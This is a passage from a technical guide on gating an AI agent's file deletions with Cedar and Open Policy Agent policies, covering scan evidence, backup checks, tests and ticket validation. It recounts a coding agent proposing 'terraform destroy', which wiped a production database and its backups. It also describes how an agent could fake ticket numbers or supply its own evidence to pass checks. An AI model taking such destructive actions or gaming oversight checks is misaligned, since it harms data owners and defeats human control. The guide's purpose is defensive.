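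Validation prevents such errors only when requests also follow the schema. If the enforcement point sends the batch size as the text "400", Policy 4 raises an error because it cannot compare text with a number, and Cedar skips the limit. To prevent this, the enforcement point should check each request against the schema and refuse any deletion for which the diagnostics list an error, even if the decision is "allow". Policy 3 doesn't have this weakness because comparing text with `false` using `==` gives false, so the prohibition applies.

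### Where the facts come from

Cedar policies cannot read files or use a network, so the caller has to supply every fact. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes more options, including loading data in advance and fetching it during a decision.

| Source of the fact | How old it can be | What happens in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The caller puts it in the request | As old as the caller's own copy | The caller notices and can leave the field out |
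| A signed token from login carries it | Unchanged since the last login | The old value remains until the token expires |
| The engine loads it in advance | As old as the delays in copying it | The engine continues with its old copy |
| The engine fetches it during evaluation | Current, unless a cache answers | The value is undefined, or no decision arrives |

Delays in loading data add up. In an example from Open Policy Agent, a central server copies the data every five minutes and the engine downloads it every two, so the engine can be seven minutes behind. If a lawyer places a hold at 14:00, the engine could still permit the deletion at 14:05. An old list of backups might omit last night's backup of version 7, which would lead to an unnecessary referral, or include a backup that someone has since deleted, which could lead to the engine wrongly permitting the deletion.

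Fetching during evaluation avoids the delay but makes each decision depend on another service. According to Open Policy Agent's *HTTP*, the function `http.send` waits five seconds by default and does not retry unless the policy sets a number of attempts. By default, a failed call returns undefined, which is dangerous in a negated condition. Setting `raise_error` to false makes the function return status code 0 and a description of the error, so a policy can distinguish a failed lookup from a file with no hold. Turning on caching between decisions can bring back old facts, because the function can store a "not found" reply and the engine might then miss a ticket opened a minute later.

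For the bucket, the best choice is to have the enforcement point look up the hold, scan, backup and ticket just before each decision and put them in the request. Open Policy Agent recommends this when decisions based on old data would be harmful, and gives the example of a rule that lets only a file's owner delete the file. The same approach works for Cedar. A fact can still change between the decision and the deletion, so the enforcement point needs a further safeguard at commit time.

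### What to do when a lookup fails

If a lookup fails, the enforcement point should leave the field out and never fill in a default. Code often returns false when a field is missing. If the enforcement point did this for `legal_hold`, both policies would receive the same "false" as when a completed check finds no hold.

When the field is left out, a missing scan, backup or ticket record leads to the result already set in the decision table. An unknown deletion count leads to referral. An unknown hold or retention duty leads to denial rather than referral, because a reviewer looking at a malware alert could easily approve the deletion without thinking of a lawsuit, and because the enforcement point can query the storage service again a few seconds later.

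If the engine returns an error or no answer, the enforcement point should deny the deletion. Repeated failures should alert the person on call, who can block downloads of version 7 in the meantime.

### Unit tests

Each test below starts from the JSON request for version 7 and changes only what the first column describes. Otherwise, a test could get the expected "deny" for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled bucket name.

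| Change to the request | Expected decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Permit | Hazard match and backup |
| The scanner found the file clean | Deny | A backup alone is not enough |
| No backup | Refer | Hazard match only |
| The scan result names version 6 | Deny | No hazard match for version 7 |
| The backup contains version 6 | Refer | No backup of version 7 |
| No scan result | Refer | The scanner may be offline |
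| Legal hold present | Deny | Exclusion |
| Legal hold unknown | Deny | The field is not false |
| Legal hold present, with an approved ticket | Deny | The exclusion comes before the ticket |
| `installer-3.0.zip`, scanned clean, no backup, approved ticket | Permit | Valid ticket |
| The same, with an expired ticket | Deny | No condition holds |
| Six versions in one request | Refer | Over the limit |
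| Number of recent deletions unknown | Refer | The limit check fails |
| Target version sent as the text "7" | Deny | Text does not equal the number 7 |

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes how to run a whole table with one rule. The cases can be in a separate data file, with an input and an expected decision for each:

```rego
package deletion_test

import data.deletion

test_decisions[name] if {
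    some name, tc in data.test_cases
    deletion.decision == tc.expected with input as tc.input
}
```

In a test, `with input as` replaces the real input, and `opa test` reports the result of each case. The command succeeds even if it finds no tests, so an automated build should add `--fail-on-empty`. A coverage report lists lines that the engine never evaluated, such as the ticket rule if no test reached it.

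For Cedar, a short program can send the same cases to the engine, asking first about `deleteVersion` and, if that is denied, about `requestReview`. The last row does not apply because Cedar compares whole file versions. A useful replacement is a request with the batch size sent as text, which the enforcement point should deny.

### Calling the engines from agent frameworks

The AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for building AI applications, has a package that consults Open Policy Agent before each tool call. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* lists the answers `allow`, `deny` and `requires-approval`, which match the three decisions in the bucket's table. A small addition to the Rego file translates them:

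```rego
default sdk_decision := {"decision": "deny"}

sdk_decision := {"decision": answer} if {
    answer := {"permit": "allow", "refer": "requires-approval"}[decision]
}
```

The `default` line is necessary because the package allows any call that matches no rule. If the engine fails, however, the package denies the call. The function `optionalOpaPolicy` also allows every call if the developer has supplied no policy, and the wrapper `shadow`, meant for trial runs, records decisions but approves every call until the developer sets `enforce` to true. The sample policies on the page need updating because they leave out the word `if`, which Open Policy Agent has required since version 1.0.

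By default, AI SDK sends the policy the tool's name and arguments, the conversation and some application data. The model writes the arguments and much of the conversation, so the policy should not take a scan result from either. Developers can use the `toInput` function to build a different input that includes evidence from the scanner and the storage service.

The Bedrock AgentCore gateway checks tool calls against Cedar policies. It runs outside the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, so the check does not depend on how a company builds its agent. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, conditions can refer to the tool's parameters and to the OAuth token, a signed credential that accompanies the request. Neither is an obvious place for a backup record, because the agent could fill in a parameter itself and a token issued at login would be too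 old. It is safer to use the gateway to control which agents may call the deletion tool, and have the tool look up the evidence and evaluate the five policies before it deletes anything.

Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, runs Cedar inside the agent's program. Its *Cedar Authorization* page explains that the framework's handler turns the tool's name into the action and uses the same fixed resource for every call. The bucket's policies compare each piece of evidence with the resource, so they would need rewriting. They would take the file and version from `context.input`, which holds the tool's arguments, and the evidence from `context.session`, which the developer can fill using a function called a context enricher.

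Cedar by itself would skip a prohibition that causes an error, but the Strands Agents handler denies the tool call whenever evaluation fails. A policy that relies on this could become unsafe if a company moved it to an application that uses Cedar's decision alone. Errors in the enricher have a separate setting, which should be `deny` or the default `throw`, since `proceed` lets the call through. The handler also counts successful calls to each tool, which could help limit repeated deletions. The documentation says that the condition `call_count < 5` allows four calls, but a counter that starts at zero would allow five, so developers should test the exact limit.

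### What formal analysis can prove

Formal analysis can cover every possible request, whereas unit tests cover only the cases someone thought of. AWS uses automated reasoning to check whether the Cedar policies it translates from plain English are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For example, a rule that required a ticket to be both "approved" and "closed" could never permit anything.

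If `legalHold` is true, Cedar denies the deletion regardless of the scanner result, the backup or the ticket. This can be proved by hand from the bucket's policies. The `unless` condition of policy 3 is then false, so the prohibition applies, and a prohibition overrides every permission, including any `permit` added later.

The proof assumes that Cedar works as specified. Cedar's developers modeled the language in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to prove that Cedar denies requests by default and that prohibitions override permissions. Companies run a separate engine, written in Rust. The developers automatically test it against the model, which provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

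Analyzing a policy cannot establish that the facts in a request are true. If a lookup fails and the enforcement point sends `legalHold` as false, the proof about policy 3 remains valid, but the agent can still delete a file under legal hold.

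## Checking that the target is the flagged hazard

The `hazard_match` rule in the bucket's policy requires only a malicious verdict with the right file name and version number. A more detailed scan result would also show that the scanner examined the same bytes the agent wants to delete. It is harder to confirm that the verdict is correct, because even a good scanner's alarms can be mostly false when malware is rare.

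### What the scan result must contain

A sufficient record for version 7 would look like this:

```json
"scan": {
  "verdict": "malicious",
  "file": "installer-4.2.zip",
  "version": 7,
  "sha256": "5b0c...e91a",
  "detector": "bucket-scanner",
  "rule_version": "2026-10-06.2",
  "detected_at": 1791288600,
  "expires": 1791375000
}
```

The `sha256` field holds a content hash, a short value computed from every byte of the file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The rule still needs the version number, because identical copies of a file have the same hash. If the company keeps a sample of the same malware to test its scanner, that sample has the same hash as version 7.

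The file name is the weakest identifier. If someone uploads a file and immediately overwrites it, Amazon's malware scanner GuardDuty scans both versions, but not necessarily in order, according to AWS's *Supportability of Amazon S3 features*. Suppose a developer notices malware in version 7 and uploads a clean version 8. If the alert about version 7 arrives after that upload, a rule that compares only names would let the agent delete the clean file.

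Commercial scanners supply some of these fields. The table compares the sample events in AWS's *Monitoring S3 object scans with Amazon EventBridge* to those Microsoft documents for Defender for Storage, its cloud file scanner.

| Field | GuardDuty | Defender for Storage |
|---|---|---|
| File name or address | Yes | Yes |
| Version | Yes | No separate field |
| Content identifier | ETag | ETag and SHA-256 |
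| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the malware | First threat found | All names found |
| Rule version | No | No |
| Expiry | No | No |

An ETag is an identifier the storage service assigns to a file's contents. It can reveal a change, but it can't be used to look up a file in a list of SHA-256 hashes. AWS's *S3ObjectDetail* (2026) also lists a hash of the detected threat. For a ZIP archive, that might be the hash of one file inside it, so the enforcement point should compute its own hash of the whole version.

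The rule version lets the company reject results from a faulty update. Before accepting a new version, engineers can test it on files known to be harmless, including `installer-4.1.zip`. If the scanner doesn't report its rule version, engineers can't check updates this way, and the scanner's verdict alone shouldn't permit a deletion.

Expiry is already common in tools that track signs of an attack. STIX, a format for exchanging such information, requires a start date for each indicator and allows an end date, as lmodel documents. If a source gives no dates, OpenCTI defaults to 365 days for files and 30 or 60 for internet addresses, according to its *Indicators Lifecycle Management*. A year may be reasonable for an alert that an analyst will read, but it is too long for a deletion. The contents of version 7 will not change, but within that year the scanner's makers may correct the rule that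 flagged it.

The record above expires after 24 hours, an illustrative figure. The company can then request another scan, but the request must specify the object's version. Otherwise, GuardDuty scans the latest version, according to AWS's *S3ObjectForSendObjectMalwareScan*.

Some scans end without a verdict. GuardDuty skips password-protected files, and Defender for Storage doesn't scan files above 50 GB. The enforcement point should leave `verdict` out in these cases, as it does when a lookup fails.

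### Hashes, patterns and models

Scanners recognise malware in three main ways, and each makes different mistakes.

| Method | What it misses | What it wrongly matches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of known malware | New malware, and any copy with even one changed byte | A harmless file whose hash someone listed by mistake |
| Signature or pattern, such as a sequence of bytes | Malware that an attacker has rewritten, compressed or encrypted | Harmless files that contain the same pattern |
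| Model trained on examples | Malware that resembles ordinary software, including files altered to fool the model | Unusual harmless files, such as installers that change system settings |

An exact hash match is the best evidence for deletion, but an attacker can easily avoid one. Repacking the same malicious program in a new ZIP file gives the archive a new hash. Polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy, so a list of hashes will miss most copies. Microsoft claims its scanning engine detects such malware, which requires a broader method than hash matching.

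Patterns and models match files nobody has examined before, so they catch more but also raise more false alarms. A model usually produces a score, and the company chooses the score above which a file counts as malicious. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Since a wrong deletion can do more harm than a wrong alert, the threshold for deleting a file should be higher than the one for reporting it.

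### How many matches deserve deletion

Suppose the company scans 100,000 files, of which 20 are malicious. The scanner's pattern matches 99% of malicious files and 0.1% of harmless ones.

```
Malicious files matched      20 x 0.99        =  19.8
Harmless files matched       99,980 x 0.001   = 100.0
Share that are malicious     19.8 / 119.8     =  16.5%
```

Only about 17% of the matched files are malicious and should be deleted, although the pattern classifies about 99.9% of all files correctly. A malicious file is 990 times as likely to match as a harmless one, but harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 4,999 to 1, so the odds are still about 5 to 1 that a matched file is harmless. If 1,000 of the 100,000 files were malicious, the same pattern would produce 990 true matches and 99 false ones, and 91% of the matched files would be malicious. To judge how far to trust an alarm, the company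 therefore needs to know roughly how common malware is in its bucket as well as the scanner's error rates.

This weakens the mixed rule, which permits a deletion with a hazard match and a backup, or with a ticket. The earlier calculation assumed that only 2% of illegitimate requests have a hazard match. That may be realistic for an agent that deletes files for many reasons, but an agent that works through the scanner's alerts asks to delete only files with a match. If it asked to delete all 120, spread over enough days to stay within the limits, and the company had backups of 60% of the harmless ones, the rule would permit about 60 wrong deletions.

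The table shows how requiring confirmation changes the result, assuming that a second detector has the same error rates as the first and that 12 of the 20 malicious files are on a list of known malware hashes.

| Required for deletion | Malicious files deleted | Harmless files deleted | Share of deletions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern alone | 19.8 | 100 | 17% |
| Pattern and an independent second detector | 19.6 | 0.1 | 99.5% |
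| Pattern and a second detector that repeats half of the false matches | 19.6 | 50 | 28% |
| Pattern and a listed hash | 11.9 | 0 | 100% |

For 90% of the deletions to be right, the second detector can repeat no more than about 2% of the first detector's false matches. Two products that use the same supplier's signatures are unlikely to stay within that limit. The company can measure the overlap by running both detectors on files known to be harmless, but it would need many files to find enough false matches.

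Requiring a listed hash eliminates false matches as long as the list is correct, but it leaves 8 of the 20 malicious files in the bucket. Accepting either kind of confirmation would catch most of those 8. Matches with neither kind need some action short of deletion, because a few will still be malware.

### False matches on needed files

On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released a faulty set of virus definitions, DAT 5958. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, it identified the system file `svchost.exe` as malicious, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). Krebs on Security (2010) reported that affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee soon released corrected definitions, but DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explained that many companies could not distribute them with the central tool that had spread the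 faulty ones, because the affected computers were offline.

Checking the hash would not have helped, because `svchost.exe` was exactly the file that the scanner had flagged. An independent detector probably would have helped, and so would testing the definitions on a standard copy of Windows XP. The message on affected computers gave the definition version, so a rule could also have rejected every result from DAT 5958 once someone knew it was faulty.

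Microsoft's Defender made a similar mistake in 2026. After an update on 30 April, it flagged root certificates from DigiCert and removed them from the Windows trust store, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Notebookcheck reported that Microsoft had meant to detect malware signed with compromised DigiCert certificates, but that its overly broad detection logic also flagged the legitimate root certificates.

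Recovery was easier this time. In DigiCert's statement on the incident, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) expected an update to restore the certificates automatically. Notebookcheck added that administrators who restricted updates had to check for themselves.

Both products quarantined what they had flagged, disabling it but keeping a copy. Quarantine made recovery possible, but it didn't prevent the damage in 2010. Microsoft (2010) warned that quarantining `svchost.exe` would send the computer into a restart loop. Even quarantine should require a person's approval when a running system needs the file. An installer in a bucket is safer to quarantine, because a false match prevents customers from downloading it but doesn't stop a computer from working.

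### When a true match should not lead to deletion

Even real malware may be worth keeping for a while. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that organisations collect and retain evidence according to their own preservation procedures. It acknowledges that most malware incidents won't lead to prosecution, but still counts the data as evidence. If the agent permanently deletes version 7, investigators can no longer examine what the malware did, and nobody can test whether the alarm was false.

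NIST separates containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes its causes. In its example, an organisation contains malware by quarantining it and may then need to eradicate it by deleting it. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some of both, so the guidance supports quarantining first but doesn't rule out automatic deletion.

There are several ways to quarantine a file in cloud storage:

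- **Soft deletion** hides the file but keeps it recoverable. Microsoft can do this automatically when Defender for Storage finds malware, and by default keeps the file for seven days if the feature had to turn soft deletion on. Companies can choose any period from 1 to 365 days.
- **Moving the file** to a separate bucket lets the company limit access to its investigators. AWS's *Automate file sorting after Amazon GuardDuty Malware Protection for S3 scans* describes how to do this after each scan.
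- **Blocking access** leaves the file where it is, as a legal hold requires, but prevents customers from downloading it.

Microsoft recommends enabling soft deletion before automating any deletion, partly because of false positives. Seven days may be too short for an investigation, so a company should choose a period long enough for its usual investigations and permit final deletion only after it ends. The quarantined copy may also count as the required backup, depending on who can delete it and whether it can be restored.

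An exposed credential needs a different remedy. Suppose the scanner finds a working access key in `build-notes.txt`, which someone uploaded to the bucket by mistake. Deleting the file does not disable the key. Anyone who has copied the key can keep using it, and an earlier version of the file may still contain it. The company should first revoke the key so that the service that issued it stops accepting it. Deleting the file first could delay revocation if the file was the only record of which key had leaked.

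The rule should permit deletion of a file containing a key only when the issuing service confirms that the key no longer works. Until then, the agent can quarantine the file to prevent more people from reading the key. This requirement for confirmation belongs with the exclusions, because otherwise a ticket could permit the deletion while the key was still active.

### Adding quarantine to the rule

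In the Rego policy, the old `hazard_match` condition becomes `flagged`, which is enough for quarantine. Deletion needs a stricter `hazard_match`:

```rego
flagged if {
    input.scan.verdict == "malicious"
    same_version(input.scan)
}

hazard_match if {
    accepted(input.scan)
    input.target.sha256 in data.known_malware
}

hazard_match if {
    accepted(input.scan)
    accepted(input.second_scan)
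    input.scan.detector != input.second_scan.detector
}

accepted(scan) if {
    scan.verdict == "malicious"
    same_version(scan)
    scan.sha256 == input.target.sha256
    scan.rule_version in data.accepted_rules[scan.detector]
    scan.expires - input.now > 0
}
```

The two versions of `hazard_match` are alternatives, so either a listed hash or a second detector can confirm the alarm. The list `accepted_rules` contains the rule versions that have passed the company's tests. The agent must not be able to edit either list or submit scan results, because otherwise it could raise the flag itself.

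The decision block needs one new branch, directly after the one that refers a request with a `hazard_match` but no backup:

```rego
} else := "quarantine" if {
    flagged
```

If the scan result has expired, or lacks a hash or a rule version, `accepted` fails and the agent can only quarantine the file, unless a valid ticket permits the deletion. The limits on the number of files come earlier in the block, so they apply to quarantine too. When version 7 goes to a reviewer only because it has no backup, the enforcement point should quarantine it while the reviewer decides, so customers can't download the malware.

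## Checking that a usable backup exists

The bucket's policy accepts a backup if its record lists the right version and has `restorable` set to true. But a backup service could report "true" for a damaged copy, or for one that disappears along with the original.

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer at the software-hosting company wiped the wrong database server, and colleagues then found that the storage bucket for the daily backups was empty. The backup program was meant for an older version of the database and stopped with an error. Mail servers rejected the emails that should have reported the error, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups. A check that looked only at whether daily backups were scheduled would have passed.

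### Six tests for a backup

| Test | Policy field | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| The copy covers the current version | `file`, `version`, `sha256` | Backup service, with the hash from the restore test |
| The copy is complete | `status` | Backup service |
| A recent restore worked | `restore_test`, `restore_tested_at` | Restore-testing program |
| The copy survives the requested deletion | `survives_deletion` | Enforcement point, from the delete request and the backup's type |
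| The agent cannot delete the copy | `agent_can_delete` | Access management system |
| The copy outlasts the time needed to notice a mistake | `delete_at` | Backup service |

In Rego, the tests replace the old `backup_usable` rule:

```rego
backup_usable if {
    same_version(input.backup)
    input.backup.sha256 == input.target.sha256
    input.backup.status in {"AVAILABLE", "COMPLETED"}
    input.backup.restore_test == "SUCCESSFUL"
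    input.now - input.backup.restore_tested_at <= 604800
    input.backup.survives_deletion == true
    input.backup.agent_can_delete == false
    input.backup.delete_at - input.now >= 2592000
}
```

The two long numbers are example values, seven days and 30 days in seconds. If any field is missing, the rule fails and version 7 goes to a reviewer, as it would without a backup. In Cedar, the same comparisons belong in policy 2, and the schema needs the new fields.

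**Version and completeness.** Backup services provide some of this evidence. AWS's *DescribeRecoveryPoint* lists the details its backup service returns for each copy, including the resource, creation date and status. A status of "partial" means parts of a combined backup are missing, and "expired" means the copy is past its retention period but the service could not delete it. If the record covers a whole bucket, the company also needs an index showing that the copy includes version 7.

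A restore can finish without producing usable data. An answer on AWS re:Post's *Validation timeout when using restore testing* explains that AWS reports whether the restore job succeeded, but customers must check the restored data themselves and submit a separate validation status. The rule should read that validation status. The example program in AWS's *Restore testing validation* always submits "SUCCESSFUL", with a note telling developers to add the actual check. A company that used the program unchanged would approve even corrupted restores. No one can change a validation status once it is set, so the agent must not have permission to submit one before the data is checked.

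For version 7, the testing program can restore the file to an isolated location and compare its hash with the original's, without running the malware. Testing every file in a large bucket may cost too much. NIST's control catalogue, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, lets organisations choose how often to test backups and includes restoring a sample. Restoring a sample successfully shows that the procedure works, but version 7's own copy could still be damaged. The rule above is stricter because it requires testing that copy.

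Whether a backup survives can depend on the delete request. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that whoever deletes a database in RDS, AWS's managed database service, chooses whether to keep its automated backups. If they choose not to, AWS deletes the automated backups in the database's region but keeps copies in other regions and manual snapshots. The enforcement point therefore has to read the options in the request before it can fill in `survives_deletion`.

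A locked backup vault prevents early deletion, but some locks can be removed. AWS offers the same governance and compliance modes for vaults as for stored files, but a vault's compliance lock becomes permanent only after a grace period of at least three days. The vault's `Locked` property is true even during the grace period, so it doesn't prove that the lock is permanent. According to AWS re:Post, the `DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` permission lets a user remove a governance lock, so the agent should not have that permission. If someone closes the AWS account, AWS deletes even compliance-locked backups after 90 days unless the customer reopens the account.

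In *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests that backup services refuse destructive requests from all customer accounts, including those of administrators and security scanners. Exceptions would need approval through a separate channel. The agent must also be unable to delete a backup's encryption key, because the backup is useless without it.

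**Retention.** The company can use past mistakes to estimate how long it needs to keep backups. If customers usually report a missing installer within three weeks, keeping backups for 30 days usually leaves at least nine days to restore it. Microsoft's seven-day default for soft deletion would be too short. NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number of them, because an attacker could otherwise displace the good copies by creating many corrupted ones.

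### The DataTalks.Club database

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data and machine-learning engineering. The automated backups disappeared with it. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

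While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old file replaced the new one, so Terraform's list now included the production system. The agent then said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev let it run. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

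Grigorev expected to restore the backup from 2 a.m. The console still listed its creation, but the backup was gone. AWS support told him that the request was to delete everything. The likely reason is a Terraform default. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* notes that Terraform deletes a database's automated backups along with the database unless someone changes the setting.

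Support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The recovered database had 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone, and Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports the data as lost and does not mention the recovery.

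Here is the checklist for the moment before the command ran:

| Test | Situation at about 11 p.m. | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the current data | The last nightly backup was 21 hours old | Depends on the tolerable loss |
| Complete | The console listed the backup as created | Probably passes |
| Recent restore test | Grigorev had not fully tested a restore | Fails |
| Survives the deletion | The request also deleted the backups | Fails |
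| Agent cannot delete it | The agent's command did delete it | Fails |
| Outlasts the time to notice | It vanished before he noticed | Fails |

The hidden snapshot doesn't change these results. A rule should not rely on it, because AWS states only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion.

The bucket's mixed rule would have blocked this deletion even with a perfect backup, because there was no hazard match and no ticket. But a rule that required only a backup would have allowed it, because one existed at 11 p.m.

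Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, and he now exports backups to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. A count succeeds even on an empty table, so a company copying this test should compare the result with the live database. He told Rootly in the interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he still uses a single AWS account because separate ones would be too much work for one person. The new exports would therefore pass the fifth test only if the agent's credentials in that account could not delete them.

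### How old a backup may be

The age of a backup matters for a database, since restoring it loses everything written since the last backup, but not for a file that never changes, such as version 7 of an installer.

Suppose the company also has a database of software licences, and customer activations add 400 records to it every hour. A backup runs every 24 hours, and the latest is 18 hours old when an agent deletes the database.

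```
Records lost now              400 x 18 = 7,200
Just before the next backup   400 x 24 = 9,600
```

The condition "a backup exists" is true throughout, but the company loses 7,200 records. To prevent this, the database's owner first has to decide how many records the company could afford to lose. The maximum age of the backup follows from that number:

```
maximum age = tolerable loss / records written per hour
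            = 2,000 / 400
            = 5 hours
```

The rule for the database then needs one more line, with the five hours in seconds:

```rego
input.now - input.backup.created_at <= 18000
```

`created_at` must record the moment the backup's data represents. AWS records when a backup job started and when it finished, and the start time is the safer choice. If the job takes an hour and the rule uses the finish time, the backup's data seems an hour newer than it is, and the company could lose 400 more records than it intended.

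Backups also have to run often enough to meet the age limit. If a daily backup takes an hour, the copy is already an hour old when it finishes and reaches the five-hour limit four hours later. The rule would reject it for the other 20 hours of the day. For the condition to hold all day, the time between the starts of backups plus the time each one takes must not exceed five hours, so the company would have to start one at least every four hours.

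A maximum backup age based on the average rate can also be too long for busy periods. If a new release leads customers to activate 1,000 licences an hour, the tolerable loss of 2,000 records allows a backup only two hours old. The company can use the peak rate instead, or have the database count the records added or changed since the last backup and compare that number with 2,000.

After an accident in 2017, GitLab restored its data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated test. It still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The loss could have been much larger, because the alternative was a routine snapshot almost 24 hours old.

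Taking a new backup just before the deletion would reduce the loss further. The enforcement point should request it, because an agent that made its own backup would be supplying the evidence for its own deletion request. RDS can take a final snapshot as part of the deletion, but nobody could test that snapshot until the database was gone. The company can instead take a manual snapshot, then restore and check it before the deletion. Grigorev's nightly restore takes 20 to 30 minutes, during which the licence database would gain up to 200 records, so the company should stop new activations before taking the snapshot.

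### When the backup preserves the hazard

A longer-lasting backup makes most deletions safer, but when the deleted data is hazardous, the backup also preserves what the company wanted to remove. Last night's backup of the bucket contains the malware in version 7, and restoring the whole bucket after an unrelated failure would put the malware back where customers can download it. If the backup is in a vault with a compliance lock, nobody can remove the malware from it until the retention period ends.

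The rule should still not refuse a deletion because a backup contains the hazard or lasts too long. That would leave the malware in the bucket as well as in the backup. The company should instead record version 7's hash and have its restore procedure skip any file that matches. For the copy that it keeps on purpose, it has three options:

| Option | If the alarm was false | What remains of the hazard |
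|---|---|---|
| Encrypted quarantine copy with a fixed expiry | The company can restore the file until the expiry date | The whole file, readable only with the key |
| Hash-only record | The file is lost unless another copy exists | A short value that identifies the file |
| Deletion without a copy, under a ticket | The file is lost unless another copy exists | Nothing new, but older backups may still contain it |

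An encrypted quarantine copy is the best choice for version 7, because scanners raise false alarms and investigators may need the file. Encryption prevents anyone from running the malware by accident. The copy can serve as the required backup if it passes the six tests, which require it to last at least 30 days. Having it expire 90 days after the deletion would meet that requirement and limit how long the malware remains.

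The quarantine copy should have its own encryption key, which the company destroys on the expiry date so that any forgotten duplicate of the encrypted file also becomes unreadable. The company should not keep a paper copy of this key, because the malware would then stay readable after expiry. NCSC suggests keeping a paper copy of the master key in a safe, but that is so a company never loses access to its backups.

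A hash-only record takes up almost no space and lets the company find the same malware elsewhere. It cannot restore anything, so the engine should not count it as a backup. It suits a file that developers can rebuild from source code, or confirmed malware that the company has no reason to study. It is a poor choice for short pieces of personal data, such as telephone numbers, because someone who obtained the hash could compute the hash of every possible number until one matched.

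For an exposed access key, the conflict mostly disappears once the issuing service has revoked the key, which the rule already requires before deletion. An ordinary backup of `build-notes.txt` then contains a key that no longer works. Other secrets remain dangerous, such as a list of customers' passwords, because customers may use the same passwords elsewhere even after the company resets them on its own site. A file containing such secrets should be deleted without making a new copy.

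Deletion without a copy is also the natural choice when the law requires a company to erase someone's personal data, as European data protection law can when that person requests it. A new backup would work against the purpose of the deletion, and the company's lawyers should decide whether an encrypted copy with an expiry date is acceptable. Older backups may contain the data until they expire, so the company must keep a list of erased records by internal number and delete them again after any restore.

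When there is no backup to check, the mixed rule can permit the deletion only through its ticket condition. The ticket should state that no copy will remain, so that the approver knows the deletion is final.

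## Checking that a ticket authorises this deletion

So far, the bucket's policy checks only a ticket's status, target and expiry time. This is not enough, because the ticket condition can permit a deletion on its own.

### Why a ticket number proves nothing

If the enforcement point only checks that a request contains a string like `CHG-2207`, the agent can pass by making up a number. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google controls access, describes checks that look up the ticket to ensure that its number "isn't a random number typed in to satisfy a simple regular expression check".

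A ticket can have a real ticket number without having been approved. According to ServiceNow's *State model and transitions* (2025), a change request in the company's ticketing software starts in the state "New", before anyone has submitted it for review. The software stores each state as a number, including −3 for "Authorize", −2 for "Scheduled", −1 for "Implement", 3 for "Closed" and 4 for "Canceled". A rule that treats any value above −3 as approved would therefore accept a cancelled ticket. The enforcement point should accept only the states on a short list, here "Scheduled" and "Implement", and report them to the engine as "approved".

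Even a deletion that colleagues have reviewed can have the wrong target. In April 2022, the software company Atlassian wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites, but one team gave another the identifiers of whole sites instead. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier. Atlassian (2022) reported that its peer reviewers had checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. In 23 minutes, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get them back. Counting the identifiers would not have revealed the mistake, because site identifiers had replaced app identifiers. An approval therefore has to state what kind of object will be deleted and how many objects it contains.

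### What the rule must read from the ticket

The enforcement point should use the number only to find the ticket, then read the record from the ticket system with its own credentials.

| Fact | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Status | Someone has approved the ticket, and nobody has closed or cancelled it |
| Approver | The record identifies a person, since agents could approve each other's requests |
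| Entitlement | That person has authority over the installers |
| Target | The file and version match the request |
| Operation | The approval is for deletion, not for quarantine or a move |
| Number of objects | The approved number equals the number in the request |
| Start and expiry | The current time is within the approved period |
| Use | No earlier deletion has used the approval |

Red Hat's *Integration of Ansible Automation Platform with Open Policy Agent (OPA)* is a customer's request to add a similar check to an automation tool, covering a ticket's status, dates and approvals before each run. Those details alone would not show which file an approval covers.

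The ticket system knows who approved a ticket but may not know whether that person had the right to. The engine therefore needs a separate list of the people responsible for the installers, which the agent must not be able to edit. In Rego, the new `ticket_valid` rule looks like this:

```rego
ticket_valid if {
    input.ticket.status == "approved"
    input.ticket.approver in data.installer_owners
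    same_version(input.ticket)
    input.ticket.operation == input.action
    input.ticket.object_count == input.batch_size
    input.ticket.used == false
    input.now - input.ticket.starts >= 0
    input.ticket.expires - input.now > 0
}
```

In Cedar, the same comparisons belong in policy 1. Each of these facts needs its own field, because the engine can't compare a sentence such as "please clear out the old 4.2 installer" with a version number.

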